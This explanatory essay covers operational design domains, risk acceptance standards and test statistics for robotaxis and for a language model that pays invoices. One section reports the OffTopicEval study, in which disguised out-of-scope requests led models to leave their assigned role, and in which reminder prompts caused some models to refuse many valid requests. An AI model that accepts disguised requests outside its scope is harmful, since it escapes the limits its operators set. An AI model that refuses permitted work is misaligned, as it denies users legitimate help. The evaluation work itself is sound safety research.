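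Recognition is probably the harder part, because the software has to identify a situation its designers left out. Cones may contradict the lane markings, and a worker's hand signal may overrule a green light. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it classifies the situation as inside the ODD and doesn't begin a fallback. The software must also respond correctly to what it recognizes, as Waymo's flooded-road recall showed. Waymo's cars have also had trouble in construction zones.

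Designers can reduce the problem by building and testing the system to handle common surprises, which brings them inside the ODD. They can also treat any unexplained difference between the map and the road as an exit from the ODD, though this would cause many needless stops. Road authorities could help too, and ASAM wants them to be able to warn cars in advance about routes likely to exceed the cars' ODD.

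### An ODD for a language model

The same method works for a language model with a different checklist. Seven attributes cover most of what a firm needs to decide:

| Attribute | What the ODD should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | The operations the model may perform | Copy and compare amounts, but not interpret contracts |
| Source and language of inputs | Who sends them, in what format and language | Typed English documents from listed senders |
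| Length | The longest document and the longest session | Five pages, one document per session |
| Tools and permissions | What the model can read and what it can change | Read purchase orders, but not edit supplier records |
| Consequences | The largest loss from one error, and whether anyone can undo it | $5,000, recoverable from a regular supplier |
| Checkability | How someone can establish that an answer is right | The total equals the purchase order |
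| Users | Who may give instructions, and what they know | Two trained clerks |

The task type is the hardest to define. "Helping with invoices" could include advice on whether to dispute one. Verbs such as "copy" and "compare" make that reading less likely.

Limits on the type and length of inputs stop a firm from applying its evidence to inputs unlike those it tested. Good results on one-page English invoices are little reason to trust the model with a forty-page statement in Portuguese.

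The tools a model can use determine how far its errors can spread. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of models that help run computer networks, similarly argues that reliability depends critically on the controls around the model, especially as the model gains the power to change things. These controls set what the model may observe, which tools it may call, what checks it must pass and how unsafe actions are stopped.

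Consequences and checkability should be considered together, as speed and rain are for a vehicle. A firm can let a model draft an answer that is hard to check if a mistake would do little harm and a clerk could correct it. It can allow an action where a mistake would do more harm if a simple comparison would expose any error. A task should be outside the ODD if it is irreversible, hard to check and very harmful when done wrong.

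The users matter because they help catch errors. A clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years may notice an odd total that a temporary worker would miss. Members of the public may also try to trick the model, which the firm's own staff have less reason to do.

### Where the analogy fails

An ODD for language tasks has no physical boundary. A gauge can measure rain and a map can show the edge of a city, but no instrument measures whether a sentence is a request for legal advice. One email may contain an invoice, a complaint and a note that the supplier has changed banks, so part of it is inside the ODD and part outside. A car also usually approaches the edge of its area before crossing it, while a user can go from a routine question to a forbidden one in the next message.

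The difference in timing also makes it easier to stop safely. A language model can often stop at once and leave an invoice in a queue, for example, whereas a car needs time and somewhere to pull over. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends designing agents for high-stakes work to ask for clarification or abstain rather than make a confident error.

Abstaining works only if the model recognises that a request is out of scope. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how often models recognise this. They gave each model instructions for 21 specialised assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. The instructions listed permitted and forbidden topics, rules for resisting tricks and a standard reply for anything out of scope.

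Each assistant then received three sets of requests in English, Chinese and Hindi. In each language, the first set had 50 questions within the assistant's role, which three people had checked, and the second had 3,351 exam questions on subjects such as mathematics that were plainly out of scope. The third set disguised the exam questions as questions within the assistant's role. For example, a medical scheduler might get an algebra problem reworded as a question about appointment slots.

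The main test covered 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the researchers also tested six closed ones. The table gives English results for seven of the models, before and after a remedy that reminds the model of its instructions:

| Model | Plain out-of-scope requests accepted | Disguised requests accepted | Disguised requests accepted after reminder | Valid requests refused, before → after reminder |
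|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 30% | 96% | 15% | 0% → 2% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 18% | 76% | 3% | 15% → 14% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 16% | 72% | 20% | 5% → 16% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 6% | 82% | 31% | 26% → 63% |
| Mistral (24B) | 0% | 24% | 1% | 27% → 20% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 2% | 37% | 27% | 1% → 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | 1% | 63% | 6% | 3% → 43% |

A model that rejects plain out-of-scope requests may still accept disguised ones. Three large open-weight models accepted, on average, 12% of plain out-of-scope requests and 83% of disguised ones. (The 70.72% in the paper's introduction is the difference between those rates.) The best closed models accepted far fewer disguised requests, 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

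Language also made a large difference. Gemma-3 (27B) accepted 6% of the plain out-of-scope requests in English but 50% in Chinese, which is a good reason to put language in the ODD. Lei and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning makes models easier to mislead, but their results are mixed. Turning reasoning on lowered the share of disguised requests that Qwen-3 (30B) accepted from 76% to 7%, but raised it from 54% to 94% for the smaller Qwen-3 (8B).

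The reminder in the table is a sentence placed after the user's request that tells the model to forget the text above, focus on its instructions and then respond. It worked very well for Llama-3.3. Gemma-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also accepted fewer disguised requests, but they began refusing many valid ones. The other remedy asks the model to restate the request in its shortest form before responding. With this remedy, Flash-Lite refused fewer valid requests (18%) but still accepted 29% of disguised ones. A firm that tries either remedy has to measure both how many disguised requests the model accepts and how many valid ones it refuses.

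These results date from September 2025, and developers have since released newer models, so the rates can't be used to judge current products. The differences between models of the same period are more useful, because they show that a firm has to test the release it uses. The test is also a limited measure of harm. Lei and colleagues treat a harmless answer that the assistant should not have given as a sign that it has failed to stay within its boundary, but a model that solves an algebra problem will not necessarily send money to a stranger. Ordinary clerks have little reason to disguise their requests, but fraudsters do, so the rate for disguised requests matters most where text arrives from outside the firm.

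### Moving the boundary outside the model

In OffTopicEval, the boundary existed only in instructions that the model had to interpret. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (May 2026), proposes enforcing the boundary with a separate component. It defines the ODD as a certified subset of all the states of the world that an agent could meet. Before the agent acts, the component estimates the current state and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether it belongs to that subset.

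The proposed operational design domain (ODD) has five dimensions. Three come from established practice: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and the context, such as time and occupancy. The proposal adds governance, meaning who has authorised what, and social rules such as privacy. Inside the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may continue before a checkpoint. Outside the ODD, the component restricts the plan or hands over to a person.

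In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a care robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the component blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still within the ODD, so the robot may use it if it stays below a set speed.

This check is the middle of three layers. The first compares the plan with the user's intentions and the rules, and the last controls movement as it happens. If the layers' guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three hold is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2. This bound does not assume that the layers fail independently. Three layers at 99% therefore guarantee only 97% overall. If the developer updates the model, someone has to estimate the probabilities again.

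Bensalem and colleagues did not test the design, and the verdict can only be as accurate as the estimate of the state. They also argue that any safe agent needs all three layers, which is more convincing for a robot than for office software. But their separate check suits office work well, because much of the relevant state is already in a database, where ordinary software can compare two account numbers, for example, without having to understand language.

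### The invoice ODD and its fallback

The firm with 10,000 invoices a month can therefore write most of its ODD as conditions that software can check. The ODD is restrictive, so anything not listed is outside:

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Read an invoice, match it to a purchase order, enter it and pay it | The payment system offers the model no other actions |
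| Supplier | Already on the firm's supplier list | Supplier file |
| Document | Typed, in English, up to five pages | File check, then the model |
| Currency | US dollars | Purchase order |
| Amount | Up to $5,000 and equal to the purchase order | Payment system and bank |
| Bank details | Same account as in the supplier file | Comparison program |
| Users | Maria and her deputy | Login |
| Version | The March release with the current instructions | Version check before each batch |

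The payment always goes to the account in the supplier file, even if the invoice lists a different one. If the model misreads an account number, the worst result is a needless hold. The firm can add dependencies, such as a $1,000 limit on a supplier's first three invoices. It should also start a new session for each invoice, because accepting one out-of-scope request can make a model less likely to refuse others. When Lei and colleagues let a human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3 accept one disguised request, its refusal rate for plain out-of-scope requests fell from almost 100% to 53%.

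The outside checks matter most for the 1,000 difficult invoices that arrive each month. Suppose the model alone would recognise 80% of them as out of scope. It would process the other 200 and, at its 70% accuracy on such invoices, get 60 wrong. If software first stops 900 of the 1,000 and the model recognises 80% of the remaining 100, it processes 20 and gets six wrong. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the invoices the software misses may also be the hardest for the model to recognise.

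An invoice in the minimal risk condition is unpaid, has no half-finished entry in the accounts, and is in Maria's queue with a note of which condition failed. The payment system, not the model, puts it in this state. If the bank details have changed, Maria calls the supplier on the number already on file, since a fraudster may have supplied the one on the invoice. If the purchase-order database goes offline or the model's version changes, the whole batch stops and every invoice goes to the queue.

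Holding a payment can also do harm, for example if the electricity company is waiting for it, so the queue puts the earliest due dates first. The system alerts the deputy when an invoice is within three days of its deadline and Maria has not opened it.

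## Deciding how reliable is reliable enough

An ODD specifies where a system may operate, but not how often it may fail there. Every system makes some errors, so whoever grants permission has to decide how much residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) is acceptable. They should express that decision as acceptance criteria, which are results or thresholds that the parties set before testing begins. The parties to the dispute over Waymo's cars and school buses had not agreed on any such criteria.

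### Four standards

Positive risk balance requires an automated system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers would. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW applied it to a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams. They compare injuries per hour of driving in three categories: all injuries, severe or fatal injuries, and deaths. In each category the system must satisfy

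*k* × (system's rate) < (human drivers' rate)

where *k* is a safety factor greater than 1. In their illustrative figures, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 150 in the middle category. If *k* were 2, the system would have to cause fewer than 75.

A system that passes should leave fewer people hurt, and because the categories are separate, a fall in minor injuries cannot make up for a rise in deaths. The main weakness is that a fair comparison is hard to make. Deaths are so rare that the evidence can take years to collect, and a software update may make it out of date, as the safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* It is also unclear which crashes to count. BMW leaves out crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. Koopman objects to excusing a crash on the grounds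 that someone else was to blame, since a car that had time to brake for someone running a red light should have braked. BMW's exclusion is compatible with this only if someone impartial decides which crashes the system could have prevented.

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "globally at least as good", and comes from railway engineering. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, say it requires a new system to exceed the safety and performance of existing ones, which is slightly stricter than "at least as good". The standard protects gains that people already enjoy, and it uses the old system's record as the benchmark. It is less useful for the first system of its kind, which has no predecessor, and it is easy to meet if the predecessor was poor. The word "globally" also means that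 one thing can get worse if others improve. For example, Waymo's August 2025 release could have been better overall than the previous version and still have introduced the school-bus fault.

Car engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace this definition to ISO 26262, a standard on malfunctions, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers examine hazards one by one, so a regulator can act on a single dangerous behaviour even when the car is safe on average, as NHTSA does with its recalls.

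"Unreasonable risk" has no agreed meaning for Level 3 and above, as Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) observe in *Risk Management Core*. European law tells manufacturers to set their own acceptance criteria. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo uses but give no numerical targets, which they want industry and regulators to agree on later. Requiring the absence of unreasonable risk can also miss a system that is mediocre at everything. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads would probably become more dangerous, but no specific defect would justify a recall.

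Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. Careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably.

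The "careful and competent" standard is higher than that of the average driver, and testers can observe the behaviour it describes before anyone is hurt. The Department decided against a numerical target partly because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, and partly because casualty figures become available only after authorisation. But participants in its workshops found the phrase ambiguous. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact standard, that of a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The Department also assumes that the roads will become safer if each vehicle behaves well, which it can confirm only once the vehicles are in use. Ministers plan to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

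The standards overlap in law. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) found in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that UN and EU rules define unreasonable risk as more risk than a competent and careful driver would pose. German rules contradict themselves. Under one passage, a vehicle loses its permit if the authorities cannot rule out hazards to life, which would ban every vehicle if read literally. Another passage allows the risk typical of local traffic, and a third calls for more safety than human drivers provide.

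The choice of standard can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the invoice firm's March release gets 1% of routine invoices wrong, compared with 2% for the previous release and 5% for the clerks, and its errors cost no more than theirs. But unlike the previous release, it sometimes pays a credit note, which reduces what the firm owes, as if it were a bill.

| Standard | Question for the firm | Result |
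|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Does the model do less damage than the clerks? | Pass |
| GAMAB | Is it at least as good overall as the last release? | Pass |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Does it have a specific fault that the firm should not accept? | Fail |
| Careful and competent clerk | Would a careful clerk have avoided this error? | Fail |

The firm can keep the release and still meet all four standards if the payment system blocks credit notes, which puts them outside the ODD.

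### Choosing the comparison

A comparison with "human drivers" can mean several things. An average over all drivers includes those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Britain's Law Commissions proposed three possible standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the competent and careful driver standard and 39% opposed it. Several respondents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

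A fair comparison with human drivers also depends on their cars and roads. A new robotaxi has airbags, stability control and automatic braking, and it may drive slowly on good roads. Koopman considers it unfair to compare such a vehicle with a human-driven fleet that includes 20-year-old cars on bad roads in dangerous weather. The human benchmark also differs several-fold between regions, according to slides by Koopman (2023). Under Britain's draft principles, the human data should therefore come from comparable places and circumstances, and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

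Suppose a robotaxi has 50 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and that people driving on the same streets have these invented rates:

| Comparison | Human crashes per 100 million miles | Robotaxi's result |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 80 | 38% fewer |
| Sober, attentive drivers | 55 | 9% fewer |
| Sober, attentive drivers in new cars | 40 | 25% more |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows whether fewer people will be hurt if the robotaxi replaces a typical mix of drivers and cars. The second is a better test of the software's driving, because even software that drives badly is never drunk. The third matters to a city that could spend the same money on getting safer cars onto its roads.

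For some tests, Waymo uses a version of the second comparison in which the benchmark is a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. Koopman thinks this is too simple because it considers only the response to a visible conflict. A good driver also slows down near a crowd before anyone steps into the road.

Werling and colleagues point out that narrowing the ODD can make the benchmark stricter if human drivers have fewer accidents in the smaller domain. For example, a feature that does not operate in rain has to beat human drivers' record on dry roads.

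The firm faces the same choice. Its clerks get 95% of entries right at their usual pace, but might get 99.5% with twice the time. The model gets 99% right on routine invoices, which is better than the clerks at their usual pace but worse than they might do with more time. If the firm would never pay for the extra time, the real alternative to the model is clerks working at their usual pace. The slower work is still a useful benchmark because it shows which of the model's errors are avoidable.

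### What a good average can hide

An average counts every death equally, regardless of who died and how. In Koopman's deliberately extreme example, automated cars cut American road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. The public would be right to object, despite the lower total.

A less extreme version moves the risk from passengers to pedestrians. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022. If robotaxis protected their passengers perfectly but tripled pedestrian deaths, about 22,600 people would die each year, roughly 44% fewer than now. But pedestrians would bear all of the remaining risk, and many of them would never ride in a robotaxi. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) similarly argues that society might reject an overall improvement if more cyclists died.

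Robotaxis also cause some new kinds of harm. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the person and then pulled over, dragging them underneath. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Nobody has proved that this interference injured anyone, so a comparison of injury rates would leave these cases out.

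Koopman proposes several minimum requirements, none of which can compensate for another. A car would have to match human drivers on average, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver, obey traffic law except for good reason, and not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. Once it met every requirement, nobody could hold it back for being imperfect. Favarò and colleagues also want both overall rates and evidence about single events, and they assess encounters with pedestrians and cyclists separately.

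Such requirements can be too strict. If a system saved thousands of lives but one more cyclist died each year, vetoing it would be hard to defend. Koopman's word "substantive" and the British draft's "disproportionate" leave room for judgement, but someone has to decide how large an increase they allow. The groups also need to be named in advance, because anyone who compares enough groups will find one that looks worse by chance.

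Suppose 500 of the firm's 9,000 routine invoices come from sole traders who use unusual layouts. Clerks get 5% of routine invoices wrong, or 450 in total, including 25 from sole traders. The model gets only 90 wrong, but 60 of those are from sole traders. Total errors fall by 80%, while the error rate on sole traders' invoices rises from 5% to 12%.

### The argument for early release

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research institute RAND, argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. They modelled road deaths in 500 possible futures, with different assumptions about sales, travel and how quickly the cars improve. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, they compared releasing the cars when they are 10% better than current American drivers with waiting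 until they are 75% or 90% better. Early release saved more lives in the long term in every future they explored, and in the short term in nearly all of them.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples:

| | Release when 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
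| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release therefore saves about 520,000 more lives. Cars that drive more miles improve faster, and people start replacing their old cars 20 years sooner. In this example, the early cars become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones, so much of the benefit probably comes from earlier sales. This means a stricter standard would lead to far fewer extra deaths if it delayed release by one year rather than twenty.

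Kalra herself replied that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, so the right point was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. The worry is plausible because people expect automated cars to be safer than human drivers, according to research cited in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023). RAND's earlier commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) favoured the average-driver standard but warned that manufacturers might then make cars only as safe as the rules required.

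Other replies concern what the model leaves out. A count of total deaths does not show whether pedestrians or children bear more of the risk. Koopman and Widen note that robotaxis could also attract passengers from public transport, which is much safer than driving. A regulator who wants to release cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers also has to know when they have reached that point, and Kalra and Groves acknowledged that no accepted method existed for determining this.

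Their argument is convincing against a demand for perfection, but it gives much less support to 10% as the right threshold. Koopman does not demand perfection either. The remaining disagreement is about how long his extra requirements would delay release, which the two examples do not measure. Waymo's reported crash record is already much better than a 10% improvement, so in its case the dispute is mostly about those other requirements. (Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company that develops automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the report.)

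### When to check the model's work

Errors in office work usually cost money, so a firm can compare the cost of checking with the cost of leaving the work unchecked. The comparison needs five quantities:

- *p* is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- *c* is the cost of checking one output.
- *d* is the share of errors that the check catches.
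- *r* is the cost of redoing the work after the check has caught an error.

Without a check, the expected cost per output, meaning the average over many outputs, is *pL*. With a check, the firm always pays *c*. If the output is wrong, it also pays *r* when the check catches the error and *L* when it does not, so the expected cost is

*c* + *p*[*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

Leaving the output unchecked is cheaper when *pL* is less than this. Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides gives *pdL* < *c* + *pdr*, and so

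*p* < *c* / (*d*(*L* − *r*))

The rule assumes that *L* is larger than *r*, since otherwise catching an error saves nothing. It also assumes that the checker never changes a correct entry.

Suppose a proper check of an invoice takes a clerk six minutes and costs $4. An uncaught error costs $300 on average, the clerk catches 80% of errors, and re-entering an invoice costs $10. The threshold is then 4 / (0.8 × 290), or about 1.7%. The model's 1% error rate on routine invoices is below the threshold and its 30% on difficult ones is far above it. If the firm let the model enter both kinds, the monthly costs would be:

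| What the clerks check | 9,000 routine invoices | 1,000 difficult invoices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $27,000 | $90,000 | $117,000 |
| Everything | $42,120 | $24,400 | $66,520 |
| Only the difficult invoices | $27,000 | $24,400 | $51,400 |

The model's average error rate of 3.9% is above the threshold, so a manager who looked only at the average would check every invoice and overspend by $15,120 a month. The table covers only checking, whereas the firm's ODD sends difficult invoices to clerks from the start. That may be cheaper still, depending on the cost of entering them by hand.

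If an uncaught error costs $3,000 instead of $300, the threshold falls to about 0.17%, and even routine entries need a check. At a 1% error rate, checking is worthwhile once the loss exceeds $510. The loss includes only money the firm doesn't recover, which may be much less than the invoice total because a regular supplier will usually return an overpayment.

A poor check raises the threshold. If tired clerks catch only 40% of errors, the threshold doubles to about 3.4%, because each $4 spent on checking buys less protection. The higher threshold does not make the model's work safer, so the firm should look for a better check before giving up on checking.

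### When expected cost is the wrong test

The formula works when errors are frequent enough to measure and small enough to absorb, and when the firm bears the loss. It can be misleading when a rare error would ruin the firm. Suppose the bank had no payment limit and one invoice in two million led to a $2 million fraud that bankrupted the firm. The expected loss is $1 per invoice, so the formula would reject a $4 check. But the firm handles 120,000 invoices a year, so it has about a 6% chance of going bankrupt each year, and a bankrupt firm cannot make up the loss later. The firm also could not have measured the risk, because it would take almost 17 years to handle two million invoices. A payment limit at the bank removes most of the danger without a check on every invoice.

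Irreversible acts need a similar safeguard. If the model emails one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, nobody can take the message back. A high value of *L* accounts for some of this, but not for the benefit of waiting. A message held for a day can still be sent, and someone may notice in the meantime that the address is wrong. The firm should require a delay or a person's approval for acts that it cannot undo, even when the error rate is below the threshold.

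The formula also leaves out harm to outsiders unless the firm chooses to include it. Suppose a late payment costs the firm $15 in staff time but costs a sole trader $400 in missed rent and bank charges. If the firm counts only its own loss, *L* is $15 and the threshold is 100%, so it would never check. Including the trader's loss raises *L* to $415 and lowers the threshold to about 1.2%, roughly a tenth of the sole traders' 12% error rate. Even with this loss included, the formula can justify harming a few people to save money for others. The sole traders didn't choose the model and get none of the savings, so the firm should also set a limit for them, such as an error rate no higher than the clerks' 5%.

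Finally, expected cost does not distinguish scattered errors from a single error that many copies of a system make at once. If each of 10,000 monthly invoices has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the firm can expect about 100 errors a month and will rarely see more than 130. If instead a faulty update has a 1% chance each month of getting every invoice wrong, the average is still 100, but one month in a hundred brings 10,000 errors. Every copy of a model can make the same mistake on the same day, which ten clerks seldom do. Robotaxis have had this problem too. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding attributed to a concert overloading the mobile phone network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped.

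The firm can limit this kind of damage by paying invoices in batches of 500 and checking 20 from each batch before releasing it. That takes 400 checks a month and costs $1,600. If an update got every invoice wrong, the clerk would almost certainly catch it in the first batch. If it got only one invoice in ten wrong, a clerk who catches 80% of errors would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one in that batch.

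## Testing readiness before release

An acceptance criterion is useful only if someone can test whether the system meets it. The simplest evidence is a long run without a failure. The required length depends on the failure rate the tester wants to rule out, and for rare failures it can be longer than any developer can manage.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of cases, independently each time. The chance that it gets *n* cases in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* successes and no failures can then work out how high *p* could be before such a run became very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance of 5%, the limit is the value of *p* that solves

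(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If there are no failures in *n* trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, a hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%.

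The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 3/*n* or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The chance that a system is good once it has passed may not be 95%, because it also depends on what share of the submitted systems are bad.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their report, they took a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match it. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

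No developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. Paddock said in a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Ten million miles without a death would show only that the rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. The 100 million miles that Waymo had passed by July 2025 are little more than a third of the distance without a death needed to show a rate no higher than the human one.

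The 275 million mile figure also applies only if nobody dies during the test. If the test allows one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

### How many invoices to test

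The invoice firm can test readiness more easily, because its errors are more common and each test case costs little. It wants to show that the model's error rate is below 1.72%, the rate at which checking every entry becomes worth the cost. This takes 173 correct invoices in a row, or about 275 invoices with at most one error.

Short tests have a serious drawback, which is that they reject good systems. The table shows how often a model with a true error rate of 1%, comfortably better than the threshold, would pass four tests that all offer 95% confidence:

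| Test | Invoices | Chance that a model with 1% errors passes |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 173 | 18% |
| At most one error | About 275 | 24% |
| At most 20 errors | About 1,700 | 80% |
| No errors in any of six kinds of invoice | 1,038 (173 of each) | 0.003% |

A firm that chose the cheapest test would probably reject a model it should accept. The 1,700-invoice test costs $6,800 at $4 a check, which a firm that handles 10,000 invoices a month can afford.

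The firm still has to test each kind of invoice separately. The model gets 12% of sole traders' invoices wrong, but a random sample of 173 routine invoices would include only about ten from sole traders, and the model would have a 28% chance of getting all ten right. However, requiring a perfect run on all six kinds is unrealistic, as the last row of the table shows.

A sensible compromise is to hold the whole batch to the 1.7% standard and each kind of invoice to a looser one, such as the clerks' 5%. If a model makes no more than five errors on 210 invoices of one kind, that is enough to show an error rate below 5% for that kind. A model with a 1% error rate on every kind would pass all six tests about 88% of the time. A model with a 12% error rate on sole traders' invoices would almost certainly fail.

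### When the arithmetic does not apply

These sample sizes assume that the trials are independent. If the 173 invoices come from only 20 suppliers, each with its own template, the model may get every invoice from a supplier right or every one wrong. In that extreme case the firm has 20 trials, and the rule of three puts the error rate below 15%, not 1.7%.

Test cases must also come from real use. An employee who picks invoices from a tidy folder will tend to pick clean ones. A random sample from March can also mislead if there are more credit notes and temporary suppliers in December.

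The system must also stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who says the RAND argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's August 2025 release broke that assumption. A firm also breaks it when a release fails the test and the firm adjusts the instructions and retests until a version passes. If every version had an error rate at the threshold, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten passed would be 40%.

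Finally, the test result depends on how many errors the grader notices. If the clerk who grades the test catches only 80% of them, 173 apparently correct invoices show an error rate below about 2.2%. To reach its threshold, the firm would need either 216 apparently correct invoices or a second clerk to grade the same 173.

### Evidence without the miles

Most miles are uneventful, so developers save time by testing the situations in which crashes happen. In a scenario test, engineers stage or simulate one situation, such as a car cutting in, and vary its speed, distance and timing. Suppose a close cut-in happens once every 1,000 miles. If the software handles 300,000 representative cut-ins in simulation without a crash, the rule of three puts the risk of a cut-in crash below one per 100,000 cut-ins, or one per 100 million miles. Collecting the same evidence on the road would take about 300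 million miles.

That saving depends on an accurate estimate of how often cut-ins occur and on a simulator in which other drivers behave realistically. It also applies only to cut-ins. A simulator with no flooded roads, for example, would not have exposed the fault behind Waymo's recall of May 2026.

Shadow running avoids some of these problems because it uses real cases as they arrive. The system produces its answers, nobody acts on them, and the developer compares them with what people did. The invoice firm could let the model process all 9,000 routine invoices for a month while clerks process them as usual. If the model got 1% wrong and the clerks got 5% wrong, the two would disagree on about 535 invoices. A senior clerk could settle those in about 54 hours, while checking all 9,000 would take 900 hours.

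The firm must not treat the clerks' entries as the right answers, because a perfect model would then appear to be wrong 5% of the time. It should also check a sample of the cases where the model and the clerk agree, since both may misread a smudged 3 as an 8. Shadow running also cannot show what happens after the system acts. If a shadow system in a car would have braked where the human driver did not, the recording doesn't show how the car behind would have reacted.

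A safety case combines such evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The firm's case might start with the claim that the March release can pay routine invoices up to $5,000 without a check. That claim would rest on narrower ones, for instance that the error rate is below 1.7% and that the model cannot change an account number. The test results would support the claim about the error rate, and the design of the payment system would support the claim about account numbers. A reviewer would then look for facts that would undermine each claim, such as a supplier having changed templates since the test.

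### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo uses this mixture of evidence to decide whether a release is ready. The company reviews each candidate against twelve criteria, some of which measure how the car drives and others whether engineers have finished their safety work:

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards, estimated their likelihood and worst plausible harm, and dealt with those above a risk target |
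| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car handles conflicts that others start, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
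| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and strandings |
| Rules of the road | Scores on traffic-law scenarios and expected rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of, and performance in, situations that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
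| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have resolved known bugs, judged by the worst harm each could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether someone has reviewed and approved each remaining risk above "very low" within a time limit |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in service and respond, if necessary by suspending it |

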